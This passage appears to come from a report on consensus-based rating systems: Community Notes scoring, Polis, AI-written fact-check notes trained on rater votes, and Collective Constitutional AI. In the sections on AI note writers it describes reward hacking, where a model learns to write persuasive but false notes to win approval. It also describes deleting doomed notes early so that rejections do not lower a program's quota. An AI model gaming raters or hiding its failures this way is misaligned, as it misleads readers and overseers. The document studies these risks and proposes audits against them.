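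Another rule identifies notes that both sides dislike. It applies when at least three raters on each side of zero have rated a note. The note becomes "not helpful" if the average rating is 0.4 or less on each side and the mean of those two averages is 0.3 or less. A note that averages 0.35 on one side and 0.20 on the other would be rejected, while one averaging 0.9 and 0.1 would not, because the sides disagree about it.

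The program also fits separate versions of the model to different sets of ratings. One covers countries where Community Notes is well established, another covers countries where it is newer, and others cover particular topics. A model for one topic can place raters differently from the general model, which helps if people who agree about taxes disagree about a war.

Community Notes waits at least 30 minutes after a note first qualifies as helpful before showing it, to stop notes from appearing briefly and then vanishing. If a separate model predicts that the note will lose its helpful status, the wait can last up to three hours while more ratings come in.

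### Whether the selected notes are better

Wojcik and colleagues, who all worked at Twitter, tested the new rule with survey experiments on the site's users. They showed some people a misleading post alone and others the same post with a note, then asked both groups whether they agreed with the post's main claim. In December 2021, people who saw notes chosen by the new kind of model were 41 percent less likely to agree than people who saw no note. Notes chosen by the old 84 percent rule reduced agreement by 22 percent, the same as the average for all the notes tested.

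The team used that survey to choose among eight candidate methods, and the best result in such a comparison is often partly due to luck. They tested the chosen method on new notes in April 2022 and found a reduction of about 26 percent. This is the safer estimate, although the second survey did not include notes selected by the old rule for comparison.

The bridging rule had a larger effect on how readers received the notes. In the first survey, it raised the share who found them helpful by about 3 percentage points among Democrats and 10 among Republicans, compared with the other selection methods. But agreement between opposing contributors does not guarantee that opposing readers will like a note equally. In the second survey, nearly 80 percent of Democrats but only about half of Republicans found the selected notes helpful.

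The best-known audit of accuracy covers notes about COVID-19 vaccines. Mathew Allen, John Ayers and others searched 45,783 notes from the year to December 2023 and found 657 on the subject. According to CIDRAP's *X's crowdsourced tool to counter COVID untruths mainly accurate, credible, researchers say*, they drew a random sample of 205, and the reviewers, who included an infectious-disease doctor and a virologist, agreed on accuracy 96 percent of the time before they settled their differences. UC San Diego's *Study Finds X’s (Formerly Twitter’s) Community Notes Provide Accurate, Credible Answers* reports that 97.5 percent of the sampled notes were entirely accurate, 2 percent were partly accurate and 0.5 percent, a single note, was inaccurate.

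The margin of error is about 2 percentage points, so false approvals were clearly rare on this subject. It is less clear how much the bridging rule contributed, because the audit did not compare published and unpublished notes. If 95 percent of the unpublished vaccine notes were also accurate, the rule would have added little accuracy while rejecting many good notes. Note writers also had a great deal of published evidence on vaccines to cite, and 93 percent of the notes in the sample cited sources of high or moderate credibility.

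### Effects on sharing

Twitter also ran an experiment during ordinary use of the site, randomly choosing which users would see notes. Those who saw them were 25 to 34 percent less likely to like or repost the posts with notes attached. Because users were assigned randomly, the notes fairly certainly caused the difference. Technical delays sometimes put people in the wrong group, so the true effect was probably larger. The experiment did not measure how far the posts spread in total.

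To estimate how notes affect total spread, researchers have compared each post that received a note with a *synthetic control*, a weighted mixture of similar posts without notes, chosen so that its views, likes and reposts matched the real post's until the note appeared. Any difference after that is the estimated effect of the note. They estimated that notes reduced later reposts by nearly half, but reposts over a post's whole life by only about 11 percent, because much of the sharing happened before the note appeared. This evidence is weaker than a randomised comparison because other events, such as news coverage of the same false claim, could coincide with the note.

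Both study designs show that a visible note discourages sharing. The small effect over a post's lifetime is the more useful figure for someone designing a system, because it reflects the delay before opposing groups agree.

### How Meta adapted the method

In January 2025 Meta announced that it would replace its professional fact-checking programme in the United States with community notes on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. In a request for advice from the Oversight Board, which reviews its moderation decisions, Meta said it first built the system on X's published algorithm. It now combines two measures into one score and publishes a note if the score passes a threshold. "Helpfulness" counts the helpful ratings from contributors who have rated enough notes, and "consensus" reflects whether those ratings come from people who disagreed in the past.

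Meta illustrates this requirement with three contributors. Alex and Harshita rate five notes on football videos as helpful, and Maria rates all five as unhelpful. Although each note has two votes to one in favour, none appears, because Alex and Harshita have no history of disagreement. A sixth note that all three rate as helpful has a better chance of appearing.

Meta has not disclosed the threshold or how it combines the two measures, so an outsider can't work through one of its notes as in the table above. X publishes both its code and its ratings, and a submission in *Community Notes Public Comments to the Oversight Board* (2025) points out that its analysis of X's notes would have been impossible without them. Unless Meta releases similar data, outsiders can't measure its false approvals or false rejections.

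Meta publishes some of the rules in *Community Notes*, last updated in September 2026. Contributors must rate ten notes before their ratings count. A published note can disappear if opinion shifts during its first two weeks, after which its status is locked. A post's author can ask for a further review by different contributors, and the note stays visible in the meantime. Notes do not reduce how widely a post is distributed.

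Meta also asked the Board which countries it should leave out. The method needs a history of disagreement, and Meta was unsure how it would work where people divide more by ethnicity than by political ideology. The company is now testing it in 16 Latin American countries, where people can sign up as contributors but notes do not yet appear on posts.

### Group-aware consensus on Polis

Polis takes a more direct approach by sorting voters into groups and looking for statements that every group supports. Participants write short statements and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on one another's. Governments have used it for questions such as how Taiwan should regulate Uber. Most of the statements are opinions with no correct answer, so a bridging rule here is meant to stop a large group from outvoting a small one.

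Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), in *Polis*, describe the calculation:

1. Record each vote as +1, −1 or 0 and fill each gap with the statement's average vote. Leave out anyone who has voted on fewer than seven statements.
2. Use principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which votes differ most, to place each participant on a two-dimensional map.
3. Sort the participants into two to five groups of near neighbours, choosing the number that gives the most clearly separated groups.
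4. For each group *g* and statement *c*, estimate the probability that a member agrees.
5. Multiply these probabilities across all the groups.

The last two steps are

P(g, c) = (1 + agree votes in g) / (2 + all votes in g)

consensus(c) = P(g₁, c) × P(g₂, c) × …

The added 1 and 2 set the estimate at 50 percent for a group that hasn't voted yet and keep one or two votes from pushing it to 0 or 100 percent.

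Suppose the town's 100 participants form a group of 80 and a group of 20, and everyone votes on two statements.

| Statement | Agree in group of 80 | Agree in group of 20 | Overall agreement | Consensus score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close the High Street to cars | 76 | 4 | 80% | 0.94 × 0.23 = 0.21 |
| Build a shelter at the hospital stop | 56 | 14 | 70% | 0.70 × 0.68 = 0.47 |

A plain vote would put the road closure first, but the consensus score puts the bus shelter first because both groups support it.

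Polis uses this score to rank statements and sets no approval threshold. A designer who adds a threshold has to adjust for the number of groups. If 70 percent of every group agrees, the score is 0.49 with two groups but 0.17 with five. Taking the square root for two groups, or the fifth root for five, gives 0.70 in both cases and makes the scores comparable.

Multiplication also allows strong support in one group to make up for weak support in another. A statement with 95 percent agreement in one group and 52 percent in the other scores 0.494, slightly more than the 0.49 for a statement with 70 percent in both. *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (2023) instead ranks statements by their lowest agreement in any group, which would put the second statement ahead by 70 to 52. That seems the better rule if the aim is to protect minorities, although the lowest figure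 is unreliable when a group is very small. A project with Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders, *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025), applied both this rule and the Community Notes model, and kept statements that did well on either.

Community Notes places each rater on a continuous scale instead of in a group, and someone near the middle has little influence on which side a note appears to favour. Polis has to put that person in one group or another, but its score is easier to explain to voters and needs less data. Wojcik and colleagues had 124,241 ratings from 3,261 people after removing notes and raters with few ratings. A town with a few hundred voters would probably do better to form two groups from past votes and require majority support in each.

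Requiring agreement between groups would also mean collecting more votes. An entry with five votes may have only one from the smaller group, which is weak evidence of what that group thinks. The town could keep its ordinary rule for bus times and require at least five votes from each group on entries about disputed subjects.

### When both sides are wrong

Groups that usually disagree can still agree on something false. If supporters and opponents of the cycle lane all rely on the same outdated timetable, they will approve the same false entry. A bridging rule removes errors that only one group makes, but has no effect on errors they share. Wojcik and colleagues acknowledge that notes are not guaranteed to meet any minimum standard of accuracy.

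The rule guards against errors that follow political loyalty, which are the ones a crowd is most likely to make on political subjects, and the vaccine audit found few errors of other kinds. The "incorrect" tags offer some further protection, though they too depend on what raters believe. As in any other review queue, random audits against outside evidence are still necessary.

*A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) tested whether vague statements win support across groups because everyone can read their own meaning into them. In four sets of Polis data, each with two opinion groups, the statements that both groups supported were no more ambiguous than the rest, and in some of the data they were less so. The result covers only statements of opinion, written by people who weren't trying to satisfy a bridging rule. People might start to use bland wording if they learn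 that it passes.

### When the scale misses a division

A single scale of viewpoints can miss a conflict between groups that are divided along some other line. Suppose 90 percent of a country's raters speak the majority language and 10 percent a minority one, and that each language group is evenly split between left and right. A note misrepresents the minority. All the majority-language raters approve it and all the minority-language raters reject it, so approval is 90 percent on both the left and the right. Under the same assumptions as in the earlier example, the note's helpfulness is 0.61 and its viewpoint is 0, so it passes easily.

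Polis could catch this if its groups matched the voters' languages. With 90 voters in one group and 10 in the other, the note's consensus score would be only 0.08. But if most of the other statements divide voters into left and right, Polis may group them that way and miss the problem too.

Wojcik and colleagues tested a second scale, but it reduced the model's typical prediction error only from 0.076 to 0.073, and they judged that it made the results harder to interpret and reproduce. That was a reasonable decision for a small American pilot. But an average over all ratings is a poor measure of how well the model fits a minority that casts a tenth of them, and the figures come from one country. Topic models partly address this, since a model fitted only to notes about language policy would probably find the division between language groups.

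The choice of groups is a political decision, even when software makes it. *Computing Consensus* (2026) argues that the technologists behind Polis are producing a particular idea of democracy. A minority has a veto only if the calculation recognises it as a group, so the organisers should publish the groups and let people challenge them.

### When a correct item stays hidden

A bridging rule gives each side something close to a veto. If opponents of the cycle lane reject every favourable entry, however good the evidence, none will pass. People can also organise to use this veto. Columbia Journalism Review describes a note that refuted an unsupported claim about Jacqueline Kennedy and reached helpful status within about three hours. The claim's author then asked more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to rate the note unhelpful, and about a day later it had lost that status.

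Poynter (2024) looked at popular posts about the American election on election day and found 849 notes on 166 posts. Only 24 of the notes were rated helpful. This suggests that few notes are published under the rule when political feeling is strongest, which is also when a correction could matter most. The figures don't show how many good notes were wrongly rejected, because only 55 of the items examined could be fact-checked and several notes on the same post can make the same point.

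Wojcik and colleagues recognized that in an extreme case the system might select good notes only on trivial topics, but reported that in practice it also selected good ones on contentious political and health questions. The vaccine audit partly supports them, since 37 percent of the notes in its sample dealt with conspiracy theories.

Defenders can also point to problems with the alternatives. Twitter argued in 2022 that ranking by engagement favours divisive content, and that bridging offsets this. A plain majority would publish more notes, but on disputed subjects the result would depend on which side had recruited more raters. Readers who saw one-sided notes might then stop trusting the accurate ones as well. The strength of this argument depends on how harmful a false approval is compared with a false rejection. If it is 20 times as harmful, it is worth losing many good notes to keep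 out a few bad ones, but if the two are about equally harmful, the missing notes are a serious loss.

The town can partly avoid that problem by treating a split between groups as a reason to investigate. If 90 percent of supporters but only 10 percent of opponents approve the entry about faster buses, more votes are unlikely to settle the matter. Someone can compare the bus company's journey times before and after the lane opened, and the town can accept or reject the entry on that evidence.

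## AI-written Community Notes: votes that both approve and train

A bridging rule can only select from existing notes, and AI programs have written a growing share of these since September 2025. The ratings that determine which notes the public sees also help train those programs.

Li, De and colleagues proposed this arrangement in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025). Three of the nine authors worked on Community Notes at X. In their design, people and AI programs both write notes into one pool, and only people rate them. They argue that readers trust Community Notes because of who rates the notes, not who writes them.

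They also proposed using the ratings for preference training, a method they call reinforcement learning from community feedback:

1. Train a separate model, the reward model, to predict how people with different viewpoints would rate a note.
2. Combine the predicted ratings into the helpfulness score that the bridging rule would probably give the note.
3. Adjust the writing model so that it produces more notes with high predicted scores.

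Because the reward depends on predicted agreement between opposing raters, a note that pleases only one side gets a low reward. Li and colleagues warned that a model might learn to write persuasive notes that are wrong, which they call "helpfulness hacking", or settle on one bland, inoffensive style. They also warned that the number of notes might overwhelm the raters.

### Earning the right to propose notes

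Developers connect their programs to X through a public interface, the AI Note Writer API. Raters don't see a new program's notes until its 50 most recent ones pass three automatic checks, which Miller and colleagues describe. At least 95 percent of the notes must have working links, and at least 98 percent must pass a classifier that screens for harassment and abuse. The last check uses ClaimOpinion, a small model trained on past ratings to predict whether people will find a note helpful. At least 30 percent of the notes must score above the 20th percentile of notes that reached helpful status, and no more than 30 percent may score below the 5th percentile.

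None of these checks assesses whether a note is true, so a false note with a working link and a neutral tone could pass all three. Of the 65 accounts that had started the test, 32 published notes and only 5 failed the ClaimOpinion check. Another 13 never submitted 50 notes, and 15 passed but published nothing.

After the test, a program's daily quota depends on its hit rate, which is the number of notes with helpful status minus the number rated not helpful, divided by the total number of its recent notes.

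| Hit rate | Notes allowed per day | Helpful minus not helpful, per day |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 15 | about 1 |
| 10% | 50 | 5 |
| 15% | 200 | 30 |
| 20% or more | 500 | 100 |

Doubling the hit rate from 10 to 20 percent therefore allows ten times as many notes. Other limits stop sudden surges and cut the quota to two or five notes a day after a run of rejections. Human-written notes with enough ratings to judge have a combined hit rate of 1.4 percent, and a program with that record could publish only the minimum of five notes a day.

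The quota discourages spam, but it also rewards easy subjects. *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* describes first-hand a program meant to correct election rumours. Notes on contested claims seldom passed, so the program began writing about health as well to raise its output. Its notes on harmless questions, such as what causes body odour, reached helpful status, but raters reacted very badly to notes saying that COVID vaccines are safe.

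Suppose a program has a hit rate of 5 percent on elections and 25 percent on harmless topics. If it writes only about elections, it may publish 15 notes a day. If it divides its notes equally between the two, its hit rate is 15 percent and it may publish 200 a day, including 100 about elections. Writing about harmless topics therefore lets it publish more notes about elections, but raters have to read both kinds.

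### How X's own writer works

The largest user of the interface is the Community Writer, an open-source program built by the team that runs Community Notes. It has to pass the same entry test and stay within the same quotas as other programs. X sorts posts into four feeds for these programs, based on how many people have requested a note or otherwise shown doubt, for example by asking Grok, X's chatbot, whether a post is true. The smallest feed has about 430 posts a day and the largest about 24,400. The median post is ten hours old when it appears in the smallest feed and three hours old in the largest, so a program that can handle the largest feed can respond much sooner.

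The Community Writer processes a post in five steps:

1. A model predicts whether the post will get a helpful note from anyone. Except in the smallest feed, the program skips posts with poor prospects, including those that too few people will see.
2. Two versions of Grok research the post and draft up to three notes each. One has had extra training on what contributors found helpful, and the other follows more detailed instructions. Either can decline to write.
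3. ClaimOpinion picks the best draft from each version.
4. Filters discard weak drafts. One is a Grok model trained to predict helpful status. Another looks for mistakes that recently led to rejections, and another compares images in the post with screenshots of the cited sources.
5. The remaining notes go to human raters. The program checks the ratings every minute and deletes notes that are unlikely to succeed. It normally waits for five ratings, but deletes a note after three or four if the prediction is very confident.

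Past votes therefore influence which posts the program chooses, how it writes, which drafts it submits and which notes it withdraws.

Deleting a note after three negative ratings can save a lot of work. Suppose 100 of 1,000 notes would reach helpful status, and that raters reject those notes 30 percent of the time and the other 900 notes 60 percent of the time. Deleting every note whose first three ratings are negative would remove about 194 notes that would have failed and only about 3 that would have succeeded. The real model also takes the raters' viewpoints into account.

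Deletion can protect a program's quota too. A deleted note still counts in the program's total, but apparently doesn't count as a rejection if the program deletes it before it is rejected. With 20 helpful notes and 9 rejected ones out of 100, the hit rate is 11 percent, which allows 80 notes a day. If the program deletes the 9 in time, the hit rate is 20 percent, which allows 500.

### Results for June 2026

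Over four weeks in June 2026, the Community Writer produced 41 percent of all proposed notes and 52 percent of those that reached helpful status, while its notes received 22 percent of ratings. A Community Writer note was about 1.6 times as likely to be shown as a note from anyone else, and needed about a quarter as many ratings per note shown. Part of that difference in ratings comes from early deletion, so it doesn't reflect the quality of the writing alone. Miller and colleagues, who report these figures, run both Community Notes and the Community Writer.

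AI programs have added notes to posts that had none. Of the posts with a helpful note, 42 percent had no human-written proposal and 30 percent had no AI-written one. Miller and colleagues take the missing human proposals as a sign that people were satisfied with the AI note. But some human writers may never have seen the post, or may have stopped competing with a faster program.

Eight AI contributors wrote 50.3 percent of visible Community Notes in the first three weeks of May 2026, according to Indicator, a publication that covers online deception. If one of them misreads a certain kind of source, the same error can appear under many posts.

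Writing more notes also doesn't guarantee that the posts that most need notes will get them. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, examined false posts about the 2026 American midterm elections and found notes on only 13 of them, while 93.1 percent had none, according to The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says*. An approval rate leaves these posts out because it covers only proposed notes.

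### A field test on the same posts

Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, tested their own AI writer on X from November 2025 to January 2026. Both had worked with X's staff on the 2025 proposal, but they built and ran this writer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They compared the 1,614 notes it published with 1,332 human-written notes on the same posts.

Of the AI notes, 13.1 percent reached helpful status, compared with 18.0 percent of the human notes. Raters rejected 1.1 percent of the AI notes and 4.1 percent of the human notes. The AI notes were at a disadvantage because the program writing them had access to a post only after enough users had flagged it. Where a post had both kinds of note, the human one came earlier 66 percent of the time. The median AI note got 22 ratings and the median human note 51, and the scoring program pulls the scores of notes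 with few ratings towards zero.

To correct for this, Li and Bakker kept only the ratings from people who had rated every note on a post, then reran the scoring program. The AI notes now had a slightly higher average helpfulness score, 0.21 against 0.18. They also reached helpful status slightly more often, 2.4 percent against 1.9 percent, but a difference that small could easily be chance. Both percentages are low because the correction discards most of the ratings. It also can't remove every bias, since someone who reads two notes in a row may judge the second by what they learned from the first.

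The advantage of AI notes also depended on the rater's politics. On a scale from 0 to 1, raters near the political centre scored AI notes about 0.10 higher than human ones, and the gap was similar among left-leaning raters. Among right-leaning raters, the difference was only about 0.01.

*AI Writers on Community Notes*, by the R Street Institute, an American think tank, reports a much more favourable result for AI. It covers September 2025 to March 2026 and finds that 18.0 percent of AI notes were shown, against 8.9 percent of human notes. But on the posts that Li and Bakker's program chose, human notes also succeeded 18.0 percent of the time, about twice their usual rate. Much of the apparent AI advantage may come from writing about posts that people have already flagged, whereas human contributors can write about anything, including posts that hardly anyone will see.

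### Notes that contributors help revise

In February 2026 X added collaborative notes, in which Grok writes a draft and contributors rate it and suggest changes. Engadget's *X's latest Community Notes experiment allows AI to write the first draft* quotes X as saying that the system determines whether a new version is "a meaningful improvement". So contributors vote on each version, but software selects which of their suggestions to adopt.

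*How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) covers all 19,146 versions published by early May, on 10,600 posts. Grok adopted about 38 percent of suggestions that criticised a source and 31 percent of those about wording or format, but only 1 percent of those expressing a value judgement and 4 percent of those objecting to AI-written notes. That seems reasonable for a fact-checking note, but people who oppose the use of AI can do little to change the system by commenting on its drafts.

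The last version of a note scored higher on average than the first, and notes with more revisions improved more. Suggestions that challenged the main claim were associated with some of the largest gains. Some of this improvement may not be real, because the system replaces badly rated versions more readily than well-rated ones, and a version that scored low partly by bad luck will tend to be followed by a higher score even if the text is no better. The raters also changed, as only 41 percent of those who rated the first version rated the second.

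Even so, only 1.8 percent of collaborative notes reached helpful status, compared with 14.1 percent of other AI notes and 9.0 percent of human notes. Too few people rated them. The median collaborative note had five raters across all its versions, about half the number required for a note to be shown. Each revision starts with no ratings, so improving a note can delay the decision on whether to show it.

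De and colleagues suggest carrying some of the earlier ratings over to a note's new version. The system could measure how much opinion had shifted among people who rated both versions, then adjust the other old ratings by that amount. It could also notify earlier raters when a new version appears. Better collaborative notes would fill a gap, since 76.5 percent of posts with a collaborative note had no other proposed note.

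### Whether approval follows truth

Training on votes teaches a model to write notes that people approve. If people approve notes mainly because they are accurate, the model should become more accurate. But it can also win votes with a calmer tone or more impressive sources, so a higher approval rate alone doesn't show that its notes have become more accurate.

| | True drafts approved | False drafts approved | Total approved | False share of approved notes |
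|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 180 of 900 | 5 of 100 | 185 | 2.7% |
| After learning to research better | 288 of 960 | 2 of 40 | 290 | 0.7% |
| After learning to persuade better | 270 of 900 | 20 of 100 | 290 | 6.9% |

Both kinds of training raise approvals from 185 to 290, and either would get the program the maximum quota. But with one kind, ten times as many false notes are shown as with the other.

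There is some evidence that raters stop false AI notes. CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) describes one note that said an event in September 2025 took place after Donald Trump's presidency had ended, and another that called him a private citizen while he was president. Neither was shown publicly. These errors were easy to spot, so they are weak evidence that raters would catch subtler ones. CJR also describes an AI note that wrongly dated a video of a Boston protest to 2017. It never won approval, but screenshots spread and a senator based a post on them. Contributors have to see a note before they can vote on it, so voting can't fully stop a bad draft from spreading.

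In Li and Bakker's field test, raters tagged AI notes as well sourced more often than human notes (58 percent against 51) and as argumentative or biased less often (15 percent against 22). But critical raters tagged AI notes as incorrect about as often as human notes (24 percent against 23). AI notes drew proportionally fewer critical ratings, so raters overall probably made this complaint slightly less often about them. Still, the AI notes' clearest advantages were in qualities that a reader can judge without checking the facts.

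AI notes also cited sources with better reputations for accuracy, though a note can misrepresent a good source. Their most distinctive fault was being unnecessary, often because the program had treated a joke or an opinion as a factual claim. R Street Institute found that raters complained a note was unnecessary in about half of the negative ratings of AI notes.

The field test can't show what training on votes does, because Li and Bakker used general-purpose models with written instructions, and used ClaimOpinion only to screen finished notes. In *Beyond the Crowd*, Wu, Fu and colleagues (2026) scored health notes separately for correctness and helpfulness, and found that their system, tested with 15 models, beat human contributors on both. This shows that AI-assisted notes can be accurate, but not whether rewarding approval makes notes more or less correct.

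In interviews with 29 professional fact-checkers, *Fact-checking at a crossroads* found concern that AI can sound confident and persuasive when it is wrong, and a widespread view that experts should handle high-stakes claims. The interviews don't measure how often this happens, but GPT-4o's sycophancy makes the concern plausible. The bridging rule should offer more protection than thumbs-up clicks did, because flattering one side isn't enough to get a note approved. However, people on both sides may prefer a confident tone.

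Miller and colleagues cite the audit of vaccine notes as evidence of Community Notes' accuracy, but that audit covered notes written before X admitted AI writers. Their own results for the Community Writer cover only approvals, ratings, views and speed. The evidence so far shows that AI programs win votes efficiently, but it doesn't establish how often the AI-written notes shown to users are wrong.

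### When a prediction takes the place of a vote

Filters stop most of the Community Writer's drafts before they reach a human rater. Across the four main feeds in June, it drafted notes for about 195,500 posts and submitted notes for about 37,600, or 19 percent. About 3,500 of the submissions led to a note that people voted helpful, which is about 2 percent of the posts with drafts. A post can pass through several feeds, so the number of drafted posts includes some repeats.

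The filters can't publish notes, so a false note still needs human approval. But they can reject good notes without anyone noticing. They also change which drafts people vote on. If a filter selects drafts that seem likely to win approval, the false ones that survive will be those most likely to fool raters.

Human writers provide a partial check on the program's predictions. In the largest feed, the model that chooses posts keeps only 17 percent of them and discards about a quarter of those on which a human-written note reached helpful status. X can measure this loss only because people still write notes on posts that the program skipped. If they lose interest, as Li and colleagues feared, X will find fewer of the program's omissions.

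Retraining won't necessarily correct a filter's mistakes. When a filter rejects a good draft, nobody rates it, so the next round of training contains no vote showing that the filter was wrong. The notes that do get votes are increasingly ones the old filter favoured.

R Street Institute would go further and let AI programs rate notes too, with less weight than people. It also estimates that raters would approve about 6,200 of 7,040 neglected AI notes if they rated them. The estimate assumes that each program's undecided notes would succeed at the same rate as its decided ones, but the neglected notes are probably worse, since people tend to skip unhelpful ones. Li and colleagues suggest having one model criticise a note and another defend it, with a human rater weighing the arguments and making the decision. That would help most if the models found evidence that the program that wrote the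 note had missed.

### An audit that could settle the question

An auditor could measure the effect of training on votes by giving one version of Grok the same instructions and posts before and after the extra training, then having experts check the drafts. The experts should research each claim without seeing the ratings or knowing which model wrote the note. They should separately record whether the post needed a note, since a correct note can still be unnecessary.

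If 3 percent of one model's notes were false and 5 percent of the other's, the auditor would need about 1,500 notes from each to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. The comparison should include both the raw drafts and the notes that raters approved. If the trained model wins more votes but a larger share of its approved notes are false, it has learned to persuade. The worry is unfounded for that model if it wins more votes without making more errors. The Community Writer already provides a starting point, because it may submit notes from both versions of Grok on a random 10 percent of posts. That comparison would be less controlled, since the two versions follow different instructions and both notes must first pass the filters.

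A separate test could measure what the filters wrongly reject. X could send raters a random 2 percent of rejected drafts, which in June would have meant about 3,200 extra notes, or 8 percent more than the program submitted. If 1 percent of the sample reached helpful status, that would suggest the filters block roughly 1,600 notes a month that raters would have approved, nearly half as many as the program gets approved. Experts could check the same sample for accurate notes that raters also turned down.

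X would need to repeat both tests after each round of training, because a model that hasn't learned to exploit raters' preferences this year may do so next year. X could also use the audit results to calculate the quota. Suppose a program has 22 helpful notes and 2 rejected ones out of 100, which gives it a hit rate of 20 percent and a quota of 500. If an auditor found that one of the helpful notes was false, and X counted it as five rejections instead, the hit rate would fall to 14 percent and the quota to 170. The program's developer would then have a reason to check facts even when raters were unlikely to notice an error.

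## Voting on the principles a model follows

X's AI note writers learn from votes on finished notes. A community can also vote on the principles in a model's constitution, which set out what the model should aim for. Most of these principles express value judgments, so auditors can't count false approvals, and critics have to judge the voting procedure instead.

### How a vote becomes training

Suppose a resident of the town proposes "The AI should give both sides of a local dispute," and the other residents vote to adopt it. Staff then reword it as an instruction for comparing answers: "Choose the response that best gives both sides of a local dispute."

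Constitutional AI, a training method from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, uses a written list of principles, called a constitution, in two stages. In the first, the model answers a prompt, criticises its answer against the constitution and rewrites it, and developers train the model on the rewritten answers. In the second, the model writes pairs of answers, and an AI judge picks the one in each pair that better fits a principle. These choices replace human ratings in preference training. In *Living constitutions*, Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues (2026) see the written list as the main advantage, because people can read it, cite it and argue with it, while ordinary ratings leave a model's values unstated.

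A principle affects a model only through the answers it is used to rewrite or choose between. If no training prompt involves a local dispute, or if both answers in every pair are equally one-sided, the residents' principle may change the model very little, however many people voted for it.

### Collective Constitutional AI

In 2023 Anthropic worked with the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), an organisation that works on public participation in AI, to train a language model on principles from a public vote. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, believe it was the first such model. They recruited 1,002 American adults who matched the population in age, gender, income and region, but not necessarily in race, which the recruiting company didn't track. They left out people with no familiarity with generative AI because pilots without this filter had produced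 poor data.

Participants voted on one another's statements on Polis. They had to cast 30 votes before adding a statement of their own, which cut down on duplicates and nonsense. Altogether they cast 38,252 votes, or about 38 each.

| Stage | Result | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| Proposing | 1,127 statements | Participants, after seeing 21 examples from the team |
| Moderation | 275 statements | The team, under criteria it had set beforehand |
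| Selection | The top statements, up to 95 distinct ideas | Participants' votes, with a cutoff that the team chose |
| Editing | Merged and reworded principles | The team |

The moderators removed duplicates, offensive statements and anything they considered irrelevant. For example, they excluded "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model had no means of reporting anything. The technical reason was sound, but the exclusion also kept out a question of values on which people might well have disagreed.

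The team ranked the remaining statements by group-aware consensus, Polis's measure of support across opinion groups, in this case two. To decide how many to keep, it counted 95 distinct ideas in Anthropic's existing constitution and went down the public's ranking until it had the same number. The last statement included scored 0.723. The number of ideas in Anthropic's constitution therefore determined the approval threshold, rather than any view about how much agreement a principle needs. Huang and colleagues explain that they wanted two comparable constitutions and had no "true" reference point for a threshold.

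The cutoff score of 0.723 was strict. With two groups, it corresponds to about 85 percent agreement in each, and no statement could pass with less than about 72 percent in either. But some statements near the cutoff must have passed or failed by chance. The 275 statements received at most 139 votes each on average, of which perhaps 50 came from the smaller group. When 85 percent of 50 people agree, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points.

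The team then merged similar statements so that an idea wouldn't gain influence just because several people had submitted it. Three people did this separately and settled their differences by consensus. Finally, the team reworded each statement into the form that the training method needed, and participants never voted on the reworded list. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". An answer can meet the original standard, but the new wording always favours the more respectful of two answers, even when both are respectful enough.

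### How the trained model compared

About half of the public's ideas also appeared in Anthropic's constitution. The public's list put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for disabled people, and it more often described good behaviour than prohibited bad behaviour. The team trained one model on each list and kept everything else the same, including the data and the number of training steps.

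| Measure | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness score | 6 ± 9 | 8 ± 9 |
| Harmlessness score | 0 ± 9 | 22 ± 9 |

The last two rows are Elo scores, which convert people's choices between two models into points. A model with a 22-point lead wins about 53 percent of comparisons. The model using Anthropic's list scored higher on harmlessness by a margin just large enough to be statistically significant, though *Collective Constitutional AI* treats the two models as equivalent on this measure.

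The model trained on the public's principles showed less stereotyping than the other model in all nine categories of a social bias test. The improvement was largest for disability, which fits the public's emphasis on accessibility. But the team trained only one model on each list of principles, so we can't tell how much the scores would vary between training runs. We also can't separate the effect of what the public wanted from the effect of how the principles were phrased. A third constitution, written by staff in the same positive style as the public's, would have helped separate these two effects.

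The public's model gave opinions 2 to 3 percentage points less like those of Americans across the political spectrum. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the model refusing more often to take sides on political questions. People who hold strong opinions may still want a chatbot to keep out of politics, so a model that follows the public's principles won't necessarily express the public's opinions. The same model was more forthcoming on questions of fact. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained the evidence, while the other model refused to answer.

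None of these tests measured whether the model followed its constitution. *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had investigated how closely a model trained this way follows a specific principle. A designer could test this by writing questions for each principle and comparing the answers of a model trained on the full list with those of a model trained without that principle. If the answers don't differ, the vote on that principle had no practical effect.

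### Principles applied while the model answers

A community that can't train a model can still have it follow a constitution when it answers. CIP's *Community Models* describes a tool for doing this. Members propose and vote on principles through Polis, and the tool keeps those with high support in every opinion group. For each question, the model checks the constitution, drafts an answer, evaluates the draft against the principles and revises it. This takes extra computation every time, but a community can change a principle and see the effect in the next answer.

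Three of the groups that tried voting on a model's principles were Sri Lankan journalists, Nigerian digital influencers and the Second Life Project, which is for people returning to society after long prison terms. The journalists wanted explanations of AI policy in Sinhala, Tamil and English. The influencers wanted respect for Nigeria's different cultures and religions, and warnings about ethical red lines. Members of the Second Life Project wanted the model to send people to a lawyer before a parole officer, since standard advice can put them at risk.

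All three groups finished their constitutions and got a working model, but didn't use it much. Anyone can tell an ordinary chatbot what they want, so a shared constitution added little for personal tasks. CIP concluded that collective decisions matter more where people can't adjust the system themselves, such as when a school district chooses an AI tutor or a hospital uses AI to decide which patients to see first. The town's assistant is between these cases, because residents can ask for shorter answers but can't each decide how it treats the cycle lane dispute.

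The groups also easily agreed that an AI should "be fair" but found it much harder to say what it should do differently. CIP suggests starting with questions that existing models answer badly for the community.

### OpenAI's consultation on its Model Spec

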